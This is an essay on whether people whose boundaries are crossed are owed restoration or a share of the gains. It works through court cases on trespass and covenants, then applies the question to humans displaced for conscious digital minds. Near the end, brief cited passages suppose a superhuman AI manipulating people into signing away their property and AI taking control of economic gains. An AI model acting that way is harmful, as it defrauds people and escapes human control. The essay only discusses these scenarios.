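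An 1896 case resembles Nozick's footnote about the factory that uses a field as a soot dump. A coal company had tipped waste on a neighbour's land. The court made it compensate the neighbour for the fall in the land's value and also pay a reasonable rent for using the land as a tip.

Judges later applied the same idea to promises about land. In *Wrotham Park Estate Co Ltd v Parkside Homes Ltd* (1974), a developer built 14 houses on land subject to a restrictive covenant, a promise about the use of land that binds later owners. The developer had not obtained the estate's approval for the layout, which the covenant required. The judge, Brightman, would not order the houses demolished. But the estate had not lost value, so an award based on its loss would have been nothing or a token sum.

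Brightman instead awarded what the estate might reasonably have demanded for relaxing the covenant. He accepted that the estate would never have agreed, but assumed for the calculation that it could have been persuaded. There was evidence that landowners in this position commonly asked for a third or a half of the development value. He thought a fair sum was at most 5 per cent of the developer's expected profit, partly because the estate had not protested when the plot was sold for housing. This came to £2,500, which implies an expected profit of £50,000.

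The covenant case involved no loss, so the whole £50,000 was surplus, and the award was five per cent of it. Here the percentage should apply to the road's $60,000 surplus, because five per cent of the builder's full $100,000 would be $5,000, far less than the owner's minimum price of $40,000. Adding five per cent of the surplus to that minimum would make the fee $43,000. Adding a third would make it $60,000, and adding half would make it $70,000.

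In *One Step*, the Supreme Court limited these awards. A woman had sold her share of a business that supported young people leaving care. She received £3.15 million and promised not to compete with the business for three years. She and a colleague had already set up a rival company, which they later sold for £12.8 million. An accountant for the original business put its losses at £3.4 million to £4.6 million. The lower courts let the business claim the fee it could have charged for releasing the two women from their promises. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back for the judge to measure the financial loss.

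Lord Reed, writing for the majority, held that courts should award a fee for a broken contract only when the breach takes away a valuable asset, such as the right to control the use of land, an invention or confidential information. Losing customers to a competitor is an ordinary financial loss. He said that courts readily award a fee for trespass, because the trespasser "takes something for nothing, for which the owner was entitled to require payment".

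So English law treats the lost chance to bargain as a real loss when the owner had a right to refuse.

### Is this Nozick's market compensation?

The fee is close to Nozick's market compensation, but the court bases it on what a reasonable buyer and seller, both willing to deal, would have agreed on, rather than on what the actual parties would have.

This prevents the builder from reducing his bill by claiming he would never have paid. It also helps an impatient owner who would have settled for $42,000. But it can hurt an owner who is unusually attached to her land. Suppose she would have accepted no less than $90,000, while most farmers would have sold for $30,000. If the court splits the difference between $30,000 and the builder's $100,000, it will award her $65,000, which leaves her $25,000 worse off. Market compensation in Nozick's sense could never leave her worse off, since she would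 not have agreed to a price below her minimum.

In some cases, no reasonable person would have sold. Lord Reed mentions one from 2017 and says the imagined negotiation then breaks down.

The size of the award depends heavily on what "reasonable" means. Lord Sumption agreed with the result in *One Step* but gave different reasons. He thought that where the claimant's interest is purely financial, as with a patent or a promise not to compete, a reasonable claimant would have no reason to demand more than he expected to lose. A reasonable defendant would also have no reason to share a benefit that came from his own skill or effort. If we applied this to the field, the fee would be $40,000 and the builder would keep the whole surplus.

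Lord Sumption did not apply his argument to land, where he thought an owner's exclusive control has a value of its own, and the majority did not adopt his approach. But his argument shows that an imagined negotiation gives the owner a share of the gains only if the judge already believes that reasonable people divide them.

### Can a court find the price afterwards?

Lord Reed is almost as doubtful as Nozick that anyone can reliably work out the price afterwards. He calls assessing a fee "a difficult and uncertain exercise", and describes how forensic accountants and increasingly elaborate imaginary negotiations have replaced the rough estimates of earlier judges. He also quotes another judge's warning that the figures look more precise than they are.

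American patent courts have had similar trouble. According to *The Hypothetical Negotiation and Reasonable Royalty Damages* (Jarosz and Chapman, 2013), the courts set royalties mainly by imagining a negotiation between the patent holder and the infringer at the time of the first infringement. The method dates from a 1970 decision, and the resulting royalties have attracted complaints that patent protection is out of control.

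Courts avoid part of Nozick's difficulty because they value the permission rather than predict how the parties would have negotiated. They don't have to know whether this builder was patient or had revealed that the asphalt was on its way. But they still have to choose a percentage. Lord Carnwath, who agreed with Lord Reed, noted that awards for lost covenants had ranged from 5 to 50 per cent of the development value, and found it hard to see a principled way of choosing between them.

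The better answer to Nozick is that someone has to lose out when we can't know what price the parties would have agreed on, and it need not be the owner. Lord Reed cites a case from 1721 in which a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who gave him back the empty socket. Since the goldsmith wouldn't produce the stone, the judge told the jury to assume it was of the finest quality. The builder has likewise made it impossible to learn what he would have paid. A court that applied the rule strictly would set the fee near $100,000, which seems too harsh, but the rule gives a reason for resolving doubts against him. Full compensation at $40,000 resolves in his favour every doubt about how the surplus would have been divided.

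The date of the imagined negotiation matters too. Suppose the builder expected to make $100,000, but a new town doubles the traffic and he makes $1 million. Lord Carnwath thought that a fee for past use should reflect only what the parties could have known when the use began. The owner's fee would then stay at $70,000, and she would get none of the unexpected gain. But if the court refuses to order the road removed and awards her money instead, Lord Carnwath thought it could consider later events.

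### Profit from a cave

A court that awards the builder's actual profit doesn't need to imagine a negotiation, but it has to work out how much of the profit came from the owner's property. The Kentucky Court of Appeals faced this question in *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936). L. P. Edwards had discovered a cave with its entrance on his land, about three miles from Mammoth Cave. He named it the Great Onyx Cave, widened the paths, built a hotel, advertised, and paid people to stand along the highways and recruit passing travellers. In 1928 his neighbour, F. P. Lee, sued him, claiming that part of the cave ran under Lee's land.

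Edwards replied that Lee had lost nothing. Lee's part of the cave was a hole about 360 feet underground, which he could enter only through Edwards's property. It had no rental value, and the tourists had done it no harm. So Edwards thought he owed at most a token sum.

The court found that the trespass was wilful and awarded Lee's side a share of the profits. Surveyors had measured 6,449.88 feet of cave on show to the public, of which 2,048.60 feet, a little under a third, lay under Lee's land. The trial judge awarded one-third of the net proceeds for each year from 1925 to 1930, with interest. The appeal court corrected the figure for 1930, when Edwards stopped showing the whole cave partway through the year. The corrected net proceeds come to about $70,800, and Lee's third to about $23,600 before interest.

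The evidence covered the cave's attractions as well as length. Edwards had advertised 31 scenes or objects in the cave, and 12 of them were on Lee's side. Several witnesses thought an underground river, almost all of it beneath Lee's land, was among the best things in the cave. The court left out the hotel's profits and refused to award the third of the gross takings that Lee's side had asked for.

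The court left Edwards some of the rewards of his work by deducting costs and excluding the hotel, but it made no separate allowance for his having found the cave or made it famous. Lee received a third of the net profit although he had contributed only the rock and what was under it, which the builder who says he created the gains would find hard to accept.

### How much did the owner's property add?

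Comparing what the builder made with what he would have made otherwise is a better test of what the field added than dividing his gain by the length of road. He made $400,000 and would have made $300,000 by the next-best route, so the field added $100,000. Dividing the $400,000 by length would give the owner $40,000 if a tenth of the road crosses her field and $200,000 if half of it does.

That test also has difficulties. If Edwards could have made 70 per cent of the money by showing only his own part of the cave, Lee's part added just 30 per cent, and the award of a third was too high. But Judge Thomas's separate opinion suggests that few people would have paid to see a cave that stopped at the boundary. If Edwards alone would have made only a tenth of the money, Lee's part added 90 per cent. Edwards could reply that Lee's part would have earned nothing without his entrance, so by the same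 test his own part added 100 per cent. The two contributions would then total 190 per cent of the money.

The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over the two orders in which the men could join the business. Lee would get 15 per cent of the profit if Edwards could make 70 per cent of it alone, and 45 per cent if Edwards could make only 10 per cent alone. The court's award of a third lies between these figures, so it may have been about right, but the court didn't explain it this way.

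Judge Thomas would have reached the same award on different grounds. He proposed treating the whole cave as the joint property of the landowners above it, in proportion to the length beneath each owner's land. Any of them could then run the cave for profit as long as he paid the others their shares. Thomas worried that the majority's view would let each owner wall off a section and make the cave worthless to everyone. His proposal would give Lee a share of the gains, but not a veto, whether or not Edwards had done anything wrong.

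The builder saved $100,000 rather than earning it, and on an older view a saving is not a profit. The Kentucky judges discussed an English mining case, *Phillips v. Homfray*, in which a man had carried his own minerals through passages under a neighbour's farm and then died. The English court let the neighbour claim from the man's estate for minerals taken from the farm, but not for the use of the passages, because that use had only saved him expense. This distinction seems hard to justify, since saving $100,000 leaves a person as well off as earning it.

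### The spy's memoirs

English courts rarely take away all the profit from a broken contract. The best-known exception is *Attorney General v Blake* (2000). George Blake, a former British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, published an autobiography in breach of his promise never to reveal official information he had learned in his work. By then the information was no longer confidential, and the government had suffered no financial loss. The House of Lords nevertheless held that the Crown was entitled to a sum equal to whatever his publisher still owed him.

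In *One Step*, Lord Reed described the award in *Blake*, which removes the defendant's profit, as exceptional. He rejected the view of some judges that a fee for permission is a milder version of the same remedy, with the court taking more of the profit the more it disapproves of what the defendant did. He held that the fee compensates the claimant for a lost asset and that, in contract cases, it does not depend on whether the breach was deliberate.

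The difference is clearest when someone gains through hard work. A person who manages another's affairs and owes them loyalty must normally hand over any unauthorised profit, but a court can let the manager keep some of it for effort and skill. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court considered this duty in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*, which concerned former managers who had taken a business opportunity for themselves. The Court held that the possibility of making the same profit lawfully did not excuse them. But the trial judge had let them keep a quarter of it for their work. The same allowance would reduce the builder's payment from $100,000 to $75,000. Because the builder owed the farmer no loyalty, his case for an allowance is, if anything, stronger than the managers'.

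### Gain and escape from loss

Even if damages for breach of contract don't officially depend on motive, most people seem to think they should. In *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract* (2009), the psychologists Tess Wilkinson-Ryan and Jonathan Baron asked people in online questionnaires about imaginary broken contracts. People judged someone more harshly for breaking a contract to make more money than for breaking one to avoid a loss.

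In economic terms, avoiding a loss of $60,000 leaves a builder as much better off as gaining $60,000. But people may think that someone facing a loss has a better excuse, especially if the loss would be a disaster. The questionnaires asked about broken promises, not trespass, but the findings suggest that many people would want the builder to give up his profit and would be more lenient towards someone who crossed a boundary in an emergency.

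### A ship in a storm

American courts have considered such an emergency. According to Occidental College's summary of the 1910 case, *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, on 27 November 1905 when a storm began. By the time the crew finished, at about ten that night, the weather was too dangerous for the ship to leave. They kept it tied to the dock, and the waves threw it against the timbers. Petersen notes in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* that nobody disputed that keeping the ship there was reasonable.

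The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an award of $500 for the damage to the dock, though the judges did not think the crew had done wrong. They compared the ship's owners to someone who saves a vessel by tying it up with a valuable cable he finds on the dock. He may be entirely justified in taking the cable, but he must still pay for it.

Suppose the ship was worth $50,000. Its owners would have paid almost that much to stay, so staying created a surplus of up to $49,500. The dock's owners received none of it, just as the farmer receives none when the builder pays $40,000.

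One argument for this result is that the dock's owners were not entitled to sell permission to stay. Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam*, the Vermont Supreme Court had held that a dock owner could be liable because his employee had untied a family's boat during a storm. If an owner may not turn a ship away in a storm, a captain who stays has not deprived him of a sale. Lord Shaw made a similar exception in his discussion of the borrowed horse, where the user owes a price or a hire unless the law has authorised the use.

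Nozick's view of the last water hole in a desert suggests the same conclusion, since the owner of the only dock within reach during a storm is in much the same position as the water hole's owner.

But these arguments, like the one against holdouts, are about the power to refuse, not the price. The law could forbid the dock's owners to untie the ship and still award them $5,000. The ship would be just as safe, and its owners would be $45,000 better off than if it had sunk. A captain who knew about the rule would also have no reason to put out to sea.

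Maritime law does something like this for salvage. People who voluntarily rescue a ship in danger can claim a reward that depends partly on the value of what they save. This is usually justified as a way to encourage rescuers, who take risks. The dock's owners have a weaker claim because they only owned the dock. But if ships shelter there often, paying only for broken timbers gives the owners little reward for having built a dock that can hold a ship in a gale.

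Charging the ship's owners the dock's usual calm-weather fee would be a reasonable compromise. If the dock normally charged $20 a night, they could pay that in addition to the $500. The dock's owners would then receive the ordinary price for the use of their property, but nothing extra because the captain was desperate. This wouldn't help the owner of something people need only in an emergency, because it has no ordinary price.

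### Permission from the law

Two later English cases are closer to a planned crossing for the public good. In one, a council again built housing on land subject to a covenant held by the Wrotham Park estate, this time under statutory powers. In 1993 the Court of Appeal refused to award the estate any part of what it could have charged for its consent. According to the report in Estates Gazette, the statute allowed the estate to claim only the fall in the value of its land. Sir Thomas Bingham reasoned that the council had done nothing wrong and had taken only what it was entitled to take.

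The other case had the opposite result. English tribunals can release land from a covenant in the public interest and order payment to whoever loses the benefit of it. In 1974 a tribunal did this for a company that was building six flats. It split the £19,000 development value equally between the company and the local council, which held the covenant, so the council received £9,500, according to a second report in Estates Gazette. The tribunal thought friendly negotiations would have ended this way.

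The Court of Appeal upheld the award, but as a way of estimating harm that is hard to price, such as the loss of a view. Later decisions moved further away from sharing the gains. By 2007 the court was saying that any percentage must bear a reasonable relationship to the actual loss, and that people who object to a release should not expect a windfall.

Lord Carnwath called the current law an uneasy compromise and thought Parliament should decide whether to make it more generous. He could see the force of comparing a tribunal that releases a covenant in the public interest with a judge who refuses to order houses demolished. The holder of the covenant loses the same right in both cases, and for much the same reason.

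The comparison creates a problem for Lord Reed's account of the fee. He says that it compensates the owner for losing control of a valuable asset, but an owner loses that control whether the builder trespasses or has a statute behind him. Charging only wrongdoers would make sense if the fee were a penalty for doing wrong. Bingham's answer was that an authorised builder takes nothing to which he is not entitled. That is true, but only because the law lets him cross without buying the owner's consent, and the owner can still ask why it should let him do so by paying only for her loss.

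## Are humans displaced for digital minds owed a share?

Suppose a law lets a company clear a valley to build a data centre if it leaves the 10,000 people who farm there no worse off. The company finds them equally good farms elsewhere and pays them enough to make up for the move. The computers in the data centre are conscious, and their well-being is millions of times greater than anything the farmers lost. Like the owner of a field when a statute authorises the builder, the farmers receive full compensation but no share of the gain.

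Such computers may never exist, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. If they are ever built, the surplus could be larger than in any dispute a court has heard, and everyone might have to move.

### Minds that need less

In the chapter before he discussed compensation, Nozick imagined a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than others do, as Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries would. He called it a utility monster and thought it embarrassing for utilitarians that their theory seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

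Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Some depend on digital minds needing fewer resources than humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

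Designers could also give digital minds better experiences than humans have. Humans get bored, and they stop enjoying food once they are full, but a designer could leave these limits out. Evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can stop an animal from ever reproducing again, while no single meal can add as many offspring. A designed mind could have pleasures as strong as those pains. And if well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could make a mind that only wants there to be at least fourteen stars, a desire that is already satisfied.

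*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, by David Mathers, raises doubts about several of the reasons for thinking that digital minds would get more out of each unit of resources than humans do. The first reason is that they can copy themselves quickly, but Mathers points out that this only shows they may outnumber us. A mind that never tires of a pleasure might also repeat it forever, which would be a poor life if a good one needs a balance of different things. Mathers also suspects that the most intense possible pleasure is equally intense for every mind that can feel pleasure.

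Experts don't expect the most extreme kind of super-beneficiary soon. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts what share of all digital well-being, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for well-being. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common was zero. But the question concerned each mind's capacity, regardless of how much hardware it uses. A billion minds of modest capacity that cost almost nothing to run would be super-beneficiaries in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, but they wouldn't count towards that share.

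### Three allocations

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources:

- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

To someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They suggest that to an ordinary human it may be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

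They defend the third allocation as a "wise practical compromise" that hedges against our being wrong about morality, gives some weight to each of several moral views, and makes conflict less likely. They compare it to the way societies protect expensive minorities, such as the elderly, the white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

None of this is about compensation. They would recommend the 0.01 per cent even if nobody had crossed any human's boundary, and they don't say that anyone owes it. Asking whether displaced humans have a claim to restoration or to a share of the gain extends Nozick's distinction to a case that neither he nor they applied it to.

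The 0.01 per cent might not even restore what humans have now. The compromise leaves them better off than today only if total wealth grows more than 10,000-fold. If it grew 5,000-fold, they would have half of what they have now.

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, reaches the same figure by a different argument. Hong suggests that the more well-being a group already has, the less extra well-being adds to the goodness of the world. In one version, the goodness of the world is the sum of the square roots of the two groups' total well-being. If digital minds get 10,000 times as much well-being as humans from each unit of resources, the best division gives humans 0.01 per cent of the resources, or 0.1 per cent if digital minds get 1,000 times as much. If we use logarithms instead of square roots, humans get half.

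Like the compromise, Hong's formula is not a theory of compensation, because it recommends a human share whether or not anyone has taken anything. But Hong also holds that we can't rank a world with digital minds against one without them. On that view, the good of creating them is no reason to clear the valley.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) discuss compensation mainly for machines. They tentatively suggest that we may owe it to misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with ours, if we restrict them for public safety. Nozick similarly argues that people who forbid an epileptic to drive, for their own safety, owe him compensation. Bostrom and Shulman add that well-behaved AIs may be due compensation "for the great benefit they confer on others".

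If benefiting someone can support a claim to payment, the farmers might have one too, since the digital minds benefit from their valley. A defender of restoration could say that the AIs work for what they get, while the farmers only move out of the way. But the owner of the field also only moved out of the way, and the plumber who charged extra on a Sunday night had no better claim to more than his minimum than she had to more than hers.

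### Who could have a claim?

Nozick's distinction doesn't fit every way digital minds might displace people. If super-beneficiaries take everything and humanity dies out, there is nobody left to compensate. And some people would not leave their homes for any payment, so no sum would fully compensate them and there is no surplus to measure. The question of a share arises only for people who would accept some price.

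Losing a job to a machine is a different case. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) considers workers whose wages fall because AI can do their work, and others whose wages rise. It calculates the smallest tax on the second group that would leave nobody worse off, and notes that many larger transfers are also possible. The smallest tax corresponds to restoration, and the larger transfers correspond to a share of the gains.

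But on Nozick's view, a worker whose employer replaces him with a machine is like the shopkeeper whose customers start using a new road. Nobody has crossed the worker's boundary, because he had no right to keep the job, whereas the farmers can claim that the valley was theirs. The worker may still have a good claim to help on other grounds, such as need.

### Whose lives would pay for it?

The builder kept his $60,000, but in the valley most of the gain goes to the digital minds, who didn't displace anyone and may each have only a modest life. Restoration is therefore easier to defend here than in the builder's case.

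Suppose the available resources could support a quadrillion (10¹⁵) digital lives. Giving humans 0.01 per cent of those resources would leave room for 100 billion (10¹¹) fewer. That seems a terrible loss to accept to benefit people who are already no worse off overall.

This argument also counts against restoration, because the farmers' new farms could have been data centres too. If we should always put resources where they support the most lives, we should give the farmers nothing and the super-beneficiaries everything. A defender of restoration has to say that the farmers are entitled to be no worse off, however many digital lives that prevents. But then the number of lives can't by itself determine what the farmers are owed, and we still have to ask what they were entitled to.

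It also matters whether these lives have begun. If the company sets the farmers' share aside before it switches on the computers, it creates fewer minds, but nobody dies. Some philosophers think we have moral reason to make people happy but none to create happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers replies that the strict version is a stronger claim, that an act is good only if it makes somebody better off. One can reject that claim and still think that creating happy people is neutral.

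If Mathers is right, a share agreed in advance may leave nobody worse off. But collecting it afterwards could mean switching off minds that already depend on the resources, so this argument for restoration is much stronger against farmers who claim their share late.

Shulman and Bostrom also worry that if every digital mind received the same basic income as a human, the money would run out or the payment would fall below what a human needs to live. Mathers answers that states may give more to people who need more, as they do with disability benefits. That is a good reason to give humans more per head than digital minds, but only to meet their needs, and the farmers already have enough to live on.

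### Do the farmers contribute anything?

A defender of restoration might say that the farmers only hold natural resources, and that holding them isn't productive. If the farmers had never existed, the valley would still be there. Under one of Nozick's two formulations of his benefit test, the company gains nothing by dealing with them.

This comparison gives an odd result when everybody has to move. If no humans had ever existed, there would be no company, computers or digital minds, so by this test the whole gain would be due to humanity. That can't be right either, because parents don't own whatever their children enjoy, and most of the farmers had nothing to do with building the computers.

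Nozick's other comparison, in which the farmers exist but keep to themselves, is more sensible. In that case the company doesn't have the valley, so it gains something when the farmers leave. The farmers also have reasons to stay that have nothing to do with being paid. The argument works better against someone who hears about digital minds, fences off a desert and waits for an offer.

Need is a more serious consideration. If digital minds already exist and will die without the valley, they are in much the same position as the ship in the storm, and the farmers may have no right to refuse them. Shulman and Bostrom say that moral theories built on rights and duties often don't require people to give their own possessions to whoever would benefit most. Mathers thinks this may be too confident, because at least one philosopher has argued that some of these theories demand as much giving as utilitarianism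 does.

But Mathers also doubts that super-beneficiaries would face death or serious suffering without our resources. And a company that plans to create needy minds, unlike someone caught in a storm, can foresee the need. If it could have bought the valley first or built fewer computers, it can't use their need to pay less for the valley.

### Is a share cheap?

The gain is supposed to be large enough to justify moving people without their consent. If it is, it is also large enough to share with them. Someone who thinks a gain of a trillion justifies clearing the valley can hardly deny that 99.99 per cent of that gain would justify it too, which leaves 0.01 per cent for the people who are moved.

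As a defender of restoration will say, 0.01 per cent is small only as a proportion. It is still 100 billion lives, and that number grows with the total. But the point about justification still holds, because sharing the gain wouldn't defeat the purpose of the crossing.

A share of the gain isn't owed just because it would be cheap to give, though. A billionaire could give a dollar to everyone he passes in the street without noticing, but he doesn't owe it to them. The low cost only rules out the excuse that sharing is too expensive. The farmers still need a reason why some of the gain should be theirs, and they can borrow Nozick's point that nobody has explained why the other side should always get all of it.

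In the road case, there was no good explanation for denying a share of the gains. Here, one possible explanation is that digital minds would benefit more from each unit of resources than the farmers would. But if greater benefit is what matters, it is also a reason to take away the farmers' compensation, as the utility monster would have done.

A more moderate view, on which benefits count for less as a group gets more of them, would also give more than restoration. Hong's square-root formula gave humans 0.01 per cent of the total, which is 100 million times their present wealth if the total is a trillion times what they have now. To give the farmers exactly what they had before, we have to add that they have a right to be no worse off. That right presumably comes from owning the valley, and they can say that owning it also gave them the right to refuse.

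### No worse off than when?

Restoration would require a much larger sum on some baselines than on others. Suppose all the wealth humans have today equals 1, and digital minds or equally capable machines could produce a trillion times as much.

| Baseline | What restoration requires |
|---|---|
| Today's position | 1 |
| No digital minds, and a century of growth at 2 per cent a year | About 7 |
| No digital minds, but equally capable machines that feel nothing | Up to 10¹² |
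| Digital minds exist and buy what they need | Whatever humans would have been paid |

Full compensation depends on how people would have fared without the crossing, although their position today is the easiest to measure. The farmers' grandchildren would probably have been richer than the farmers are. If the company pays only what the valley is worth today, it leaves them worse off than they would have been.

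A world without digital minds might still have machines that could do everything digital minds do but had no feelings. Humans would then be the only beneficiaries and might receive the whole 10¹². Compared with that world, giving humans 0.01 per cent would fall far short of restoration. Whoever created the digital minds would owe humans almost everything, leaving little for the minds themselves.

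That seems absurd, partly because humans weren't entitled to the 10¹² just because machines might have produced it for them. Also, the company didn't have to choose between digital minds and unfeeling ones when it cleared the valley. If it had left the farmers alone, it might have built nothing. The baseline should be what would have happened if the company had respected the farmers' boundary, not if technology had developed differently.

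The last baseline counts the lost sale as a loss. It applies only if humans had a right to refuse, because without one their claim would be circular, as the owner's claim to $70,000 would be. If they did have that right, restoring them to this baseline may be the same as giving them a share of the gains.

The share could be very large. Shulman and Bostrom warn that digital minds could multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. If huge numbers of them competed for a fixed amount of land, they would bid its price up to most of what they could earn there. The farmers would then get nearly the whole surplus from the valley, whereas two owners with interchangeable fields competing for one builder would get very little of the surplus.

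People who own nothing would do badly in the same world. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that without redistribution, the gains from faster growth would probably go to a narrow group, such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres, or that the AI itself might control them. Labourers' wages might fall below what a human needs to live even though nobody had crossed their boundaries, so compensation based on a lost sale would make landowners rich and do nothing for labourers. Anyone who thinks that all humans should share in the gains needs another argument for including them.

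Humans may also be unable to sell anything at a fair price. *On owning galaxies*, an online essay, argues that a vastly superhuman AI could find a legally binding way to make people sign away all their property. In an imagined bargain with such a buyer, the farmers might receive nothing. But a court that imagines a bargain normally assumes two reasonable parties, so it could exclude trickery just as it would exclude a second builder who planned to flee without paying.

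### Stars that nobody owns

So far, the digital minds have been using land that belongs to humans, but most of the resources they could use are in space. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the solar system could supply about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. It adds that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system.

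Using an empty planet displaces nobody. Nozick's proviso requires only that taking the planet leave others no worse off. People who would never have reached it lose nothing, so they are owed no compensation. They also have no claim to a share of the gains, because using the planet crosses no boundary of theirs and so requires no permission they could charge for.

This greatly reduces what the farmers could claim. Like the owner of the field, they have a claim only on what their own land adds. If the company could have put its computers in orbit a year later, the land added only a year's head start, so the farmers can't claim a share of everything the digital minds go on to do in space.

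A head start in space may be worth a lot, since the *Propositions* say that a society with access to unclaimed resources there could soon dwarf those without it. If nobody can get to space without first using land, metal and energy that humans own, those resources contribute much more to the gain than their size suggests. How much of an astronomical gain depends on crossing human boundaries is therefore partly an engineering question, and nobody knows the answer.

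Some people think humans have a claim to space as well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another online essay, describes about 4 billion galaxies as within reach of colonization and points out that humanity is the only known intelligent entity around to claim them. That doesn't make humanity the owner, just as a child alone on a beach has no right to charge the next child who arrives. Humans who could actually have settled a planet have lost the chance to claim it, but Nozick doesn't count that as a loss.

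One objection to his proviso is that it favours whoever acts first, and this objection is stronger in the case of space. A company with slightly better rockets could take a galaxy and owe nothing to anyone. If everyone jointly owned space, as Cohen imagined for Ann and Ben's land, the company would need other people's consent, and they could ask for part of the gain in return. But digital minds would presumably become joint owners too once they existed, and they might greatly outnumber us.

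*contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* rejects a forecast in which the distribution of wealth before human-level AI becomes permanent property in space, with some people buying up others' galaxies. The poorest people in this forecast are rich by 2026 standards, so they are no worse off than today, and the essay ranks this future among the best we can realistically expect. It objects to how the gains are divided, and compensation that only restores people to their earlier position does not address that objection.

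Bostrom and Shulman propose minimum shares for humans that don't depend on who has crossed what. They give three, and think the case for each is plausible but weaker than the one before:

- Everybody gets at least a fantastically good life.
- Everybody gets at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
- Humanity as it now exists controls a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10 per cent.

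Even a quadrillionth would give each person 400,000 stars, if there are 4 billion galaxies within reach with 100 billion stars in each. The shares of 8 billion people would add up to about 0.0008 per cent of the total, a twelfth of the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

They also think that the Outer Space Treaty and similar agreements need additions to reduce the risk of conflict over these resources. Forethought recommends delaying decisions about how to govern space. Delay would help people who can't yet reach space, but only if nobody starts taking resources in the meantime.

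### Dividing a trillion

Suppose humans have a right to refuse, and the whole surplus depends on their permission. They start with wealth of 1, and the surplus is 10¹². Humans receive x of the surplus, and digital minds receive the rest. Assume the digital minds' gain is proportional to their resources, because twice as much hardware can run twice as many minds.

Nash's rule maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If humans' gain is also proportional to what they receive, that product is x × (10¹² − x), which is largest when each side gets half.

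But people usually benefit less from extra wealth the more they have. A common assumption is that utility is logarithmic, which means that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Humans' gain is then ln(1 + x), and the rule maximizes

ln(1 + x) × (10¹² − x).

The product is largest when (1 + x) × ln(1 + x) = 10¹² − x, which makes x about 3.9 × 10¹⁰. So humans get about 4 per cent of the surplus.

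Their benefit might also have a ceiling. Suppose the gain from receiving x is x/(1 + x). Doubling their wealth then gives humans half of all the benefit that wealth could ever bring them, and multiplying it by 100 gives them 99 per cent. The rule now maximizes

x/(1 + x) × (10¹² − x),

which is largest when x² + 2x = 10¹². That makes x about a million, so humans get one millionth of the surplus.

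| Humans' gain from receiving x | Human share under Nash's rule | Human share under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule | Benefit of 0.01 per cent, compared with receiving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| ln(1 + x) | About 4 per cent | About 9 per cent | About 67 per cent |
| x/(1 + x) | One millionth | One millionth | More than 99.99 per cent |

Even a millionth of the surplus would make humans a million times richer. In every row, they end up far better off than restoration alone would leave them. But a fair share could be anything from a millionth to a half, depending on how much people can benefit from extreme wealth, and nobody has experienced wealth on that scale.

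The last column of the table bears on Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that getting 0.01 per cent of the surplus might be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as getting all of it. Mathers complains that they don't explain this figure, and guesses that they are assuming extra wealth matters less the more people have. That assumption isn't enough by itself. If utility is logarithmic, 0.01 per cent of this surplus is only about 67 per cent as good as all of it, and it would be 90 per cent as good only if the surplus were about 10⁴⁰ times what humans have now. If utility has an upper limit, however, their figure is far too cautious.

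Mathers also notes that Bostrom, in an earlier paper, thought people might find new and expensive ways to reach very high levels of well-being. If so, humans' gain would be closer to the first row, and 0.01 per cent would be a bad deal for them.

Maximising the product of the two gains does not give digital minds a larger share if they enjoy their resources more. If each unit gives them 1,000 times as much well-being as we had assumed, the product is 1,000 times larger for every possible division, so the same division still has the largest product. Humans still get about 4 per cent in the logarithmic case and one millionth in the case with a ceiling. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule has the same property, because it depends only on what fraction of the possible gain each side receives.

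Neither rule gives anyone a larger share for being a super-beneficiary. Hong's square-root formula, by contrast, gives humans less as digital minds become more efficient. A utilitarian would give the digital minds everything in both cases.

Some people will object that the bargaining rules ignore how much good the resources could do. Shulman and Bostrom see the appeal of limiting super-beneficiaries' claims to what their bargaining power allows, but they say this comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right. The figures above depend on humans being able to refuse. If digital minds or their creators could take what they wanted and pay for the loss, both rules would give humans none of the surplus.

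The figures also depend on counting humanity as one party and all digital minds as another. Suppose instead that each of 8 billion humans and 10¹⁵ digital minds bargains separately, and that everyone's gain is proportional to what they receive. Nash's rule then gives everyone the same amount, about a quadrillionth of the surplus, and humans together get 0.0008 per cent. Digital minds could reduce the human share further by copying themselves before the bargaining starts. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who made copies of himself to win an election might have to share his one vote with them. A rule for dividing the surplus could likewise treat a mind and its copies as one party.
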